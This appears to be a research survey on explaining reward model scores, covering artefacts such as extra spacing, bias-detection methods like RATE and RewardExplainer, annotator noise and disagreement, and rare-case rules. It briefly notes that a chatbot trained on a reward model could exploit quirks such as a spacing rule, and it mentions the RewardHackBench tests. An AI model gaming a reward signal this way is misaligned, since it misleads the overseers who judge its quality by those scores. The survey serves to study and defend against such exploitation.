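Reward models' scores can be hard to explain even when they contain no noise. *Poolwise* (2026) compared reward models' scores with five human ratings of each response. On one dataset, the ratings accounted for 31% to 42% of the variation in scores between responses to the same prompt. Noise in the ratings would lower these figures, but much of the unexplained variation probably comes from things the raters were not asked about.

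Some of those things are artefacts. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often scored a response higher when it had three spaces between words instead of one. On prompts about politics, the extra spaces added 0.41 points on average, although a language model judge preferred the spaced-out version only 3% of the time. Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such inherited preferences in ten leading open reward models, across several dimensions of human values. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, and found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persist.

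An auditor of the reward model needs to know about a rule on spacing, because a chatbot trained on the model's scores could learn to exploit it. In an explanation of human choices, the same rule would be a mistake that came from using the reward model as a stand-in for people. If a new rule improves agreement with the reward model but not with held-out human labels, it probably describes an artefact of the model.

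### Correlation and cause

A rule can improve predictions of a reward model's scores without describing anything that affects them. For example, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) first predicts a reward signal from how harmful each response is, then adds simple text features, such as hedging and deflection. In two of three training environments, the features explained a further 19% or so of the variation in reward. But a response that hedges usually differs in other ways too, and a regression on existing responses can't always determine which difference the reward depends on.

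The direct test is to change one feature and score the response again. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where R is the reward and y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the feature, identical in every other respect. Language models can write these versions, but they tend to make other changes as well. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typing errors when asked to change something else.

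Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice. They remove the feature, put it back, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original. If the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes both times, those changes cancel out. To test this, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

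In tests on real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be largely an artefact of such comparisons. An extracted rule about verbosity may have the same problem, since longer responses often contain more information. But double rewriting assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption may fail for length, since padding a response could have different side effects from trimming it.

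### RewardExplainer

RewardExplainer uses the results of rewriting tests as training data. He et al. first had GPT-4o explain 4,825 pairs and fine-tuned a smaller language model to imitate the explanations. The smaller model then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. A language model discarded any behaviour that was not clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response. For each remaining behaviour, it marked the words that displayed the behaviour and edited the text around them. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation to train the smaller model to favour explanations that passed both rewriting tests, one adding the behaviour to one response and the other removing it from the other response.

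They tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. The table shows the share of explanations that passed in both directions with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The first column shows results for an older method that chooses from a fixed set of attributes.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before reward feedback | RewardExplainer after reward feedback |
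|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model helped in every case. However, an explanation passes a test if the score moves in the right direction by any amount. If edits moved scores at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests, so 48% is less impressive than it looks, and the older method did no better than chance.

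Requiring both directions gives some, but not complete, protection against unwanted changes. A rewriter that improves everything it touches would raise the lower score, as predicted, but would also tend to raise the higher score, so the explanation would fail. One explanation tested was that the reward model favours direct answers. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response contained the false statement that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new sentence also corrected the response. The opposite edit is better evidence because it moved the same correct answer from the start of the higher-scoring response to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

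Even a confirmed explanation may be too narrow and miss most of the problem. Wang and colleagues found a preference for invented quotations from officials in answers about made-up events. They then tested whether the preference extended to any specific but false detail about the event, and found that adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average.

He and colleagues also grouped the explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral, including direct answers, friendly conversation and stated confidence levels. They tested explanations one pair at a time, so the results don't show how much the 15 preferences together leave unexplained. To measure that residual, a researcher would have to add the preferences to a rule set and refit it, as in steps 5 to 7. RewardExplainer could be more useful in step 4 if researchers gave it only the pairs that the existing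 rules miss.

To find biases, the researchers kept only explanations from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. They found six likely biases in RM-Mistral, such as padding and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then repeated the search for each reward model, added the resulting biases to rejected responses, and retrained the model to keep scoring those responses lower. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 74.8% and 76.2%, so the discovered biases accounted for 3.0 and 2.5 points of the improvement. For Skywork, which started at 76.9%, they added less than half a point.

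## Noise, disagreement and missing information

A rule set can mispredict a label for reasons that a new rule wouldn't fix. The annotator may have clicked the wrong response, had unusual tastes, or pictured a different user from the one assumed in the rules. Researchers can't identify the cause from a single label, so they need more labels, collected in ways that separate these causes, to find out which errors a new rule would fix.

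### Four reasons for a miss

Suppose an executor follows a list of rules favoring responses that answer the question, use bullet points, explain things precisely and keep to the point. The list could go wrong in at least four ways.

A label can differ from what the rules predict because the annotator was careless. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A repeats the question word for word, and Response B answers it. The rules predict B, but the annotator is skimming and picks A. The same annotator would probably pick B a few days later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from PRISM, in which an annotator scored a response that merely echoed the prompt at 47 out of 100 on one occasion and at 1 on another.

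Extracted rules can fail to predict an annotator's choice because that annotator's preferences consistently differ from other people's. For example, two responses might give the same advice about visiting Rome, one as a bulleted list and the other in paragraphs. The rules predict the list, which most people prefer, but the annotator chooses the paragraphs and does so again a week later. Asking the same annotator again helps rule out carelessness, and asking other people shows whether most of them share the preference.

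*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Why is the sky blue?" One response begins with light from the sun and the other with "Imagine a flashlight". A rule about precision would probably favor the first, but an annotator who pictures a five-year-old will pick the second. The rules don't specify who is asking. Researchers can test whether this explains the disagreement by telling annotators who the user is and seeing whether their choices converge, then changing the user to a physics student and seeing whether the choices reverse.

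Finally, a user mentions that their father has died and asks how to close his bank account. Response A lists the steps, and Response B offers a sentence of condolence before listing the same steps. The rule about keeping to the point favors A, but most people choose B, and they choose it again when asked later. No existing rule covers this shared preference, so adding one would help in this case.

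| Reason for the miss | Same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | After stating the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless label | Often changes the answer | Mostly side with the rules | Little change |
| Stable difference | Gives the same answer | Mostly side with the rules | Still disagree |
| Missing context | Gives the same answer if they picture the same user | Split if they picture different users | Converge |
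| Shared preference with no rule | Gives the same answer | Mostly oppose the rules | Still oppose the rules |

The categories can overlap. If all the annotators read an earlier part of the conversation that the executor never saw, most of them may disagree with the rules for a reason that isn't in the pair. Researchers should check what the annotators saw before writing a new rule.

Repeating questions also won't reveal that an annotator reads the instructions differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently while applying different standards. Interviews with annotators and statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items can uncover this.

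### What anonymous labels cannot show

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour the first response. Perhaps 70% of people always prefer it and 30% never do. Or perhaps everyone is undecided and picks it 70% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) provides notation for the difference. Let p_h be the probability that annotator h picks the first response, and let p\* be the average of p_h over all annotators. The variance of a single label then splits into two parts:

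p\*(1 − p\*) = E[p_h(1 − p_h)] + Var(p_h).

The first part comes from people's inconsistency and the second from differences between people. The total is 0.21 in both versions of the example, but in one it comes entirely from differences between people and in the other entirely from inconsistency. Two different annotators agree 58% of the time in either version, so we can only tell the versions apart by asking the same person twice. People with fixed preferences give the same answer 100% of the time, while undecided people do so 58% of the time.

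*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the overall split. Repeat labels from the same annotator measure persistent differences between annotators, and an option to abstain measures how often a forced choice hides the lack of a clear preference. Researchers need both to identify the source of a disagreement. If differences persist, the remedy is personalisation; if abstentions are frequent, it is a clarifying question; and if both are rare, the remaining disagreement is noise to average out.

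Few public datasets allow comparisons between groups of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not use PRISM for this because only one participant rates each conversation, or HelpSteer2 because its public version has averaged scores without annotator identities. MultiPref is more useful because it has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts for each of 10,461 pairs.

### When two annotators oppose the rules

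Two labels per pair are enough for a simple test of whether noise and minority tastes could account for the whole residual. For a pair x, let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks the response that the rules reject. The label residual is the average of this probability over all pairs, M = E[d(x)]. If two annotators choose independently, they both pick the rejected response with probability d(x)², and the average of this over all pairs is J = E[d(x)²].

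Now suppose that every miss is noise or minority taste. Careless annotators pick either response with equal probability, and a minority is by definition less than half of the annotators, so d(x) is at most 1/2 on every pair. It follows that d(x)² ≤ d(x)/2, and averaging over the pairs gives

J ≤ M/2.

If the rules miss 34% of labels, two annotators can both oppose them on at most 17% of pairs. The rate reaches 17% when people split evenly on 68% of pairs and all side with the rules on the rest. The minimum is 0.34², or 11.6%, which occurs when 34% of people oppose the rules on every pair. A rate between these could simply mean that some pairs are more contested than others.

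A joint rate of 22% would prove that most annotators oppose the rules on at least 10% of pairs. The excess over the limit, J − M/2, is the average of d(d − 1/2), which is positive only when d is above 1/2 and is never more than 1/2. To average 0.05, it must be positive on at least 10% of pairs.

Better rules could gain at least 10 points, which puts the ceiling at 76% or higher. This minimum follows because switching to the majority's choice on a pair where d exceeds 1/2 raises expected accuracy by 2d − 1, which is at least 2d(d − 1/2). One set of preferences that matches these minimums exactly has everyone opposing the rules on 10% of the pairs, an even split on 48%, and everyone agreeing with the rules on the other 42%.

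With two labels on each of 1,000 pairs, the five-point excess over 17% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. But a joint rate below 17% doesn't show that the rules are complete. If 90% of people opposed the rules on a tenth of the pairs and about 28% opposed them on the rest, 34% of labels would still oppose the rules, but both labels would oppose them on only 15% of pairs.

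The test also requires the two labels to come from different people, because someone with an unusual but stable taste will oppose the rules both times. The order of the responses should vary independently for each annotator, or a shared habit of clicking the left-hand response could look like a shared preference.

Comparing one annotator with a majority label that includes their own vote is circular. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with HelpSteer3, a dataset with several judgements per pair. Its main analysis withholds one annotator and tests whether stronger preferences among the others predict that person's choice. A second comparison reuses the judgements that formed the majority label, so its 100% agreement at every strength of preference is uninformative.

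Even a clear excess doesn't prove that a rule is missing from the list. The executor may have misapplied an existing rule, or both annotators may have had context it lacked. Researchers could run the test on MultiPref or AlpacaEval without collecting new data, but they would then need to read the pairs on which both annotators disagreed with the rules.

### How consistent are annotators?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Still, if people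 repeat only about two-thirds of their choices, even a method that accurately modeled each person's tastes would leave a large share of those choices unexplained.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing scores. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored very similar exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The prompt and response were identical in 44 of the 136, and the researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of those 44. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

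In another 14 cases, the researchers concluded that the annotator had formed a view on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers assigned these categories based on their own reading of each case, and they categorized only the inconsistent scores.

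Annotators' inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

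The joint test's limit of half the miss rate assumes that careless judgements are as likely to favour one response as the other. If tired annotators tend to pick the more permissive response, they could push d above 1/2 on some pairs. A joint rate of 22% would still prove that most labels on some pairs go against the rules, but not that most people would go against them after thinking about it.

### Weights for individual annotators

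Stable differences are easier to study when a dataset identifies its annotators. Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, in which many people rated enough conversations to analyse individually. For each feature j from their sparse autoencoder, they fitted

P(first response wins) = σ(α + β_{j,a} z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length and β_{j,a} is the weight that annotator a gives to the feature. They assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j means that annotators differ a lot.

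The most divisive feature was using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42. The next largest τ was 0.22. On average, people disliked paragraphs more than any other feature in the dataset, yet the researchers estimate that 18% preferred them. They calculated this share from the fitted distribution rather than by counting people, so it depends on the assumption that the weights are normally distributed.

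A rule that favours lists would be right for most annotators and consistently wrong for the rest. Suppose that when two responses differ only in format, 18% of annotators always choose paragraphs and the others always choose lists. The rule would get 18% of labels wrong, but two randomly chosen annotators would both disagree with it on only 3.2% of pairs. Adding a rule for paragraphs would not help, because no single set of rules can match both groups' choices. If the reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator, the model can only learn the average preference, so smoothed residuals would not reveal the problem either.

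Movva and colleagues then tested whether individual weights could help predict new choices. They first fitted a general model to the annotators with the fewest labels. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted the weight on paragraphs using up to 16 of that person's conversations, then tested the adjusted model on the rest. The AUC rose by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Adjusting more features might help more, but they chose one that seemed safe to personalise, unlike political views.

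*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that people often differed over length, format, personal taste and refusals. People prefer longer responses on average, but individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want.

### Separating context from preference

A reward model that misjudges the answers about the sky may have pictured the wrong user, or it may have pictured the right user and misjudged what that user wants. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these errors. Let z be a possible context for prompt x, such as a child asking, and let p(z|x) be its probability. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between the two responses in that context. The overall difference is the weighted average Δ = Σ p(z|x)Δ_z. Hats mark the model's estimates. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z|x)Δ̂_z and applying the triangle inequality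 gives

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z|x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|.

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences within each context. The second is the error in inferring the context.

Suppose the user is equally likely to be an adult or a child. Adults prefer the scientific answer by 2 points and children prefer the flashlight by 2, so the true average difference is zero. A model estimates the adults' preference correctly, but it estimates that children prefer the flashlight by only 1 point and that the user has only a 20% chance of being a child. It therefore favours the scientific answer by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points. Underestimating the children's preference accounts for 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 points of this error, which is the most that better rules about what children like could remove. Removing the other 0.9 would require better information about who is asking.

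The two sums match the total error in this example, but errors can also cancel, leaving the total below the bound. The split also depends on how researchers define the contexts. If they define none, the whole error counts as a failure to predict preferences. If a context can state which response is better, predicting the preference is trivial and the only difficulty is finding the context. Contexts are therefore most informative when they apply to many pairs and whoever writes them doesn't know the labels.

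Pitis and colleagues tested reward models on synthetic pairs in which one criterion favours the first response and another favours the second. A reward model built on Mistral-7B matched 51.0% of the labels when it was not given the criterion, about the same as guessing, and 86.7% when it was. After training on similar examples, it reached 98.5%. Rules applied to such pairs without the criterion would leave about half the labels unexplained, and none of that residual would be due to noise.

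A user profile could also serve as context for many different pairs, and 16 to 32 of a person's choices were enough to infer one. Missing context is therefore hard to separate from stable differences between annotators when the context is a lasting fact about the annotator, such as being a doctor. Stating the user's needs for each pair helps, because an annotator who is a doctor can then set aside their own professional needs when the imagined user is a child.

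### SEAL: bad labels or a shared bias?

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared a reward model with human labels and a language model's judgements on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

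r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β_k f_k(t) + ε,

where r(t) is the reward score of a text in pair i, f_k(t) is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise, and αᵢ absorbs whatever the two texts in the pair have in common. Each β_k estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points. In an earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on these pairs, it subtracted 0.85. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

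Training evidently taught the model some of what the annotators valued. Yet it still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. (The paper's abstract could suggest that this figure covers only pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the humans, but the main text gives it for the whole dataset.)

Revel and colleagues also derived GPT-4 Turbo's preferences from its marks for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared them with the human labels.

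| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed before and after training | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of all pairs because it gave both responses the same marks. The comparison in the last column must cover only the other 27%, since 86% of the first row alone would be 41% of the dataset.

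One explanation for the 34% is bad labels. If an annotator picked the worse response by mistake, two competent models would both disagree with the label. In their own checks, Revel and colleagues often could not tell the paired responses apart, and the reward model usually gave both similar scores. This suggests that many labels are at least arbitrary.

Alternatively, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias. Both learned from large amounts of text, and both might overvalue a polished answer that annotators had good reason to reject. Some evidence suggests that the reward model is biased. When another language model changed the style of a random 1% of the pairs, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in positive tone significantly predicted new disagreements. The researchers did not test whether GPT-4 Turbo had the same weakness.

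Language models also tend to agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of a sample of 300 pairs, while human annotators agreed on almost 80%. The models may have been less noisy, or they may have shared preferences that people don't have. Two models therefore can't replace two independent annotators in the joint test.

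The contrast between 86% and 34% is inconclusive, because it would appear if GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model tended to agree for any reason. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model on 86% of pairs in the first row and 66% in the last. The drop could mean that the human labels in the last row still carried information, or that those pairs were harder to judge.

Researchers could get better evidence by showing the pairs in the last row to several new annotators without revealing the original choices. If most sided with the models, the original labels were probably bad. If most agreed with the original annotators instead, the models probably share a bias that an auditor would want to identify.

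### The lens model and its missing half

Psychologists have studied departures from simple rules since the 1950s. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a study by Kenneth Hammond as its example. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four aspects of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47.

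The lens model describes such a study with two linear rules based on the same information. One predicts the judge's estimates and the other predicts the true values, which psychologists call the criterion. In 1964, Ledyard Tucker published an equation that links them:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

Here r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the estimates and the criterion. R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the predictions of its linear rule, and R_s is the correlation between the estimates and the predictions of their linear rule. G is the correlation between the two rules' predictions, and C is the correlation between their residuals, the parts of the criterion and the estimates that the rules don't predict. For example, C is positive if a psychologist gives some patients higher estimates than the linear rule would, and those patients also have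 higher IQs than the information predicts. The psychologist's departures from the rule then contain valid information, but if C is zero, they don't improve accuracy.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. (The 2008 published version has 249 tasks.) C, the correlation between what a linear model of the judgements and a linear model of the outcomes leave unexplained, averaged only 0.05. Replacing judges with linear models of their own judgements would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, because the models are perfectly consistent. Most of what the linear rules left out apparently did not make the judgements more accurate.

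Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, and replacing the experts with linear models would have improved accuracy by only 0.01. Putting the experts' averages into Tucker's equation gives an accuracy of about 0.48, of which 0.06 comes from the term with C. Some of that 0.06 probably reflects information that the experts used but the researchers had not recorded. By analogy, residuals from specialist annotators may deserve more attention than those from novices.

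These averages are rough. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that C was zero for the many papers that did not report it. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) also criticise earlier reviews for not correcting properly for differences in study design.

A more basic problem is that preference data lack a criterion, which would be a separate record of which response was truly better. A psychologist's estimate can be checked against an IQ test, but a preference label is itself the judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that had no criterion or used other people's judgements as one.

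If a second annotator's label were the criterion, C would measure whether two people depart from the rules in the same direction, much as the joint test does, rather than whether they are right to do so. Both annotators could prefer a confident answer that is false.

Some prompts have an outside criterion, such as whether a program runs or a historical date is correct. Researchers could calculate C for those prompts and check whether annotators favour correct answers when they depart from the rules. But no such criterion exists for whether a reply to a request about a dead father's bank account should offer condolences.

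## Rare cases and the long tail

An extracted list would probably not include a rule about offering condolences, however strongly people agreed with it, because few prompts mention a death. If such prompts made up 0.5% of a dataset, the rule could be right every time it applied and still barely change held-out agreement. Chatbot users raise many subjects this rare, which together form the long tail. The usual extraction methods leave most of it out by design.

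### How rare rules drop out

By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. In a study of biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 19 hand-picked rules without this threshold, which gives an idea of what it removes. On 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs, all six rules about length and style applied to more than 10%. The other 13 rules were mostly about one-sidedness, politics and vagueness, and ten of them applied to 10% or less.

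Most of those ten matched people's choices about half the time, so omitting them from a list would lose little. The main exceptions were about vagueness. Choosing the "overly general and vague" response was right on only 26.8% of the pairs where that rule applied, so the opposite rule would have been right on 73.2%. If the opposite rule applied to the same 9.6% of pairs, it would have about 230 more correct votes than incorrect ones and still fall below the threshold. A rule favouring "a definitive stance without nuance" would pass with a net score of about 80.

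ICAI+ has a lower threshold, which Clifford and colleagues set at 2% or 4%, depending on the language model and dataset. They measured each rule's coverage on at most 100 pairs. A rule that applies to 0.5% of pairs has only about a 9% chance of applying to two or more of 100 random pairs, so even the 2% threshold would usually remove it. The researchers note that keeping useful but rare rules would require testing every candidate on more pairs, and much of the extra testing would be on bad candidates.

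The sparse autoencoder used by Movva and colleagues has no such threshold, but a rare difference between responses has little influence on which 32 features it learns. Extending the list to 128 features raised the number of non-redundant features on Community Alignment from 24 to 72. The longer list described many more differences between responses but did not improve predictions, so someone judging it by its average prediction score would have no reason to keep the extra features.

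Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use an even shorter list in *From Weights to Words*. They ask a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, group the reasons into themes, and turn the most common themes into 10 or 15 dimensions. For chatbot responses, 15 dimensions captured about 6% of the variation in embeddings, which was 14% of what the best possible 15 directions could capture. Even the best 15 would therefore miss more than half of the variation. Much of what they miss may not matter to anyone's preferences, but responses evidently differ in far more ways than a short list can name.

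### Why researchers filter them

Rare rules are easy to overfit. Suppose that 400 candidate rules are each no better than a coin flip. If each one applies to five pairs, about 12 will be right on all five by luck. If each applies to 100 pairs, on average fewer than one will be right on 65 or more.

The biases study includes a likely example. The rule of selecting the response that "does not consider personal preferences" was right every time it applied in AlpacaEval, but it applied to only about three of the 648 pairs. On Chatbot Arena, where it applied to about 87 pairs, it was right 42% of the time.

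Limiting the number of rules gives similar protection. On data that Findeis and colleagues built from three planted rules, agreement improved as the list grew to five rules and then levelled off. Broader rules may also help. Under a majority vote, accuracy fell by 8.8 points from training pairs to held-out pairs with the original method and by 5.6 points with the broader rules of ICAI+, although ICAI+'s rewriting could account for some of the improvement.

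Wojtowicz and colleagues found direct evidence that a short list can help when data are scarce. In two preregistered experiments with 899 people in total, they predicted each person's choices about moral dilemmas or films from that person's earlier choices. A model steered towards the discovered dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one using random directions.

The case for some filter is therefore strong, but a minimum share of pairs is a crude one. A 10% threshold requires seven relevant pairs in a sample of 65 and 10,000 in a dataset of 100,000. In the larger dataset, a rule that applies to 0.5% of pairs has 500 relevant examples. If it is right on 90% of them, the standard error of that accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points. A minimum number of relevant pairs, combined with a correction for the number of candidates tested, would guard against overfitting without excluding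 this rule. Findeis and colleagues removed all testing and filtering at once, so their experiments don't show how much the 10% threshold contributes.

### The arithmetic of a rule for 0.5% of pairs

A small sample will probably contain no example of a rule this rare. The chance that none of 65 random pairs is relevant, the number Findeis and colleagues used for extraction in their main AlpacaEval experiment, is

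0.995⁶⁵ ≈ 0.72.

In those 72% of samples, a language model that proposes rules from individual pairs has no example from which to propose the rule. Most of the other samples contain a single example, for which the model might propose a different rule, such as one based on length. A sample needs about 600 pairs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

Suppose the rule makes it onto the list anyway and raises accuracy on the relevant pairs from 50% to 95%. Overall agreement then rises by

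0.005 × (95 − 50) = 0.225 percentage points.

On 1,000 test pairs with agreement of about 66%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so researchers could not detect a gain this small. They would need about 350,000 pairs in each sample if they tested the old and new lists on separate samples.

Testing both lists on the same pairs requires a much smaller sample, because only the changed decisions matter. If the old decisions on relevant pairs were random, about 0.25% of all decisions would change, nearly all for the better, and roughly 2,000 pairs would be enough to detect the gain. This works when decisions are made by majority vote over stored votes, but a language model that reads the whole list may also change its answers on unrelated pairs, which would add noise.

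The rule improves compression in any large dataset. Specifying one more rule from 400 candidates takes about nine bits, and this rule saves about 0.7 bits each time it applies. The savings offset the added bits after about 12 relevant pairs, or 2,400 pairs in total.

Small gains on rare cases can also add up. Forty unrelated kinds of case, each making up 0.5% of pairs, would cover 20% of the dataset. Raising accuracy on all of them from 50% to 95% would add nine points to overall agreement, about a quarter of a 34% residual, although each rule would add only 0.225 points. A reward model could learn all forty because it isn't limited to a short list of rules. Whether real datasets have a tail this large is unclear. Using 128 features worked no better than using 32, which is some evidence that they don't, at least for differences that embeddings capture.

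A rare rule may have no effect even when it is on the list. With ICAI+, about 15 rules vote on an average pair, so adding one vote changes the majority only when the others are almost evenly split. A priority vote that puts the most accurate rules first would let a rare but reliable rule decide the cases it was written for.

### Weighting pairs by severity

Held-out agreement gives a choice between two poems the same importance as a choice between two replies to someone who has taken an overdose. A severity-weighted residual drops that assumption. Let tᵢ be the target's choice on pair i, eᵢ the executor's choice, and wᵢ a number for how much a mistake on that pair would matter. Then

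severity-weighted residual = Σ wᵢ 1[eᵢ ≠ tᵢ] / Σ wᵢ.

If all the weights are equal, the weighted residual is the ordinary residual. Machine learning researchers use the same idea in cost-sensitive classification, for example when they weight a missed tumour more heavily than a false alarm.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pairs, of which 50 are severe. The rules are right on 66% of the 9,950 ordinary pairs (6,567) and 20% of the severe ones (10). Plain agreement is 6,577 out of 10,000, or 65.8%. If each severe pair has a weight of 100 and each ordinary pair a weight of 1, weighted agreement is

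(6,567 + 10 × 100) / (9,950 + 50 × 100) = 7,567 / 14,950 = 50.6%,

and the weighted residual is 49.4%. Raising accuracy on the severe pairs to 95% would add less than half a point to plain agreement and 25 points to weighted agreement.

The result depends heavily on the weight.

| Weight of each severe pair | Severe pairs' share of total weight | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 65.8% |
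| 10 | 4.8% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 33.4% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 83.4% | 27.6% |

A single weighted figure is therefore hard to interpret, but comparing two lists is often easier. Suppose a second list is right on 64% of ordinary pairs and 60% of severe ones. Compared with the first list, it gets 199 more ordinary pairs wrong and 20 more severe pairs right, so it is better whenever a severe pair counts for more than about ten ordinary ones. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 50 or 500 can still agree to use the second list. Researchers can make such comparisons possible by reporting accuracy separately for each group.

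Somebody still has to decide which pairs are severe. A developer that sets the weights after seeing the results can choose ones that make its list look good, so it should fix them beforehand. Putting severity to a vote could give a low weight to harms that most voters will never face. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic collected principles for its chatbot from about 1,000 members of the public. The final list contained principles that most voters supported and left out minority views, including on questions that sharply divided the participants.

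Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should usually respect majority opinion but defer to it less when serious constitutional rights are at stake. The equivalent here would be to set a minimum weight for certain harms before any vote.

Severity weights also don't correct bad human labels. Weighted agreement measures how well a list of rules reproduces people's most consequential choices, and some of those may be bad, such as LMArena users' votes against refusals of harmful requests.

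### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Fifty severe pairs are too few to measure accuracy well. If the rules get 10 of the 50 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Narrowing the interval to a width of about five points would take 1,000 severe pairs, and collecting those at random would mean labelling 200,000 pairs. Searching for relevant prompts first would require far fewer labels, and researchers could still estimate overall agreement by weighting each group's accuracy by its natural share of the data. The accuracy estimates will be too low, however, if researchers select pairs because the rules failed on them rather than by their content.

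Targeted sampling has helped with a related task, adapting predictions to individual annotators. When Movva and colleagues had only a few labels to work with, their predictions were better if they chose conversations in which the relevant feature was strongest than if they chose at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues sample pairs that range from nearly identical options to very different ones, which can reveal unusual contrasts without anyone choosing a topic in advance.

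For social and cultural biases, which often affect only small parts of a dataset, Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest collecting more data, proposing more rules per pair, and looking beyond the top of the list for rules that predict well in particular subsets. They also warn against treating the absence of harmful biases from a list as evidence that the data contain none.

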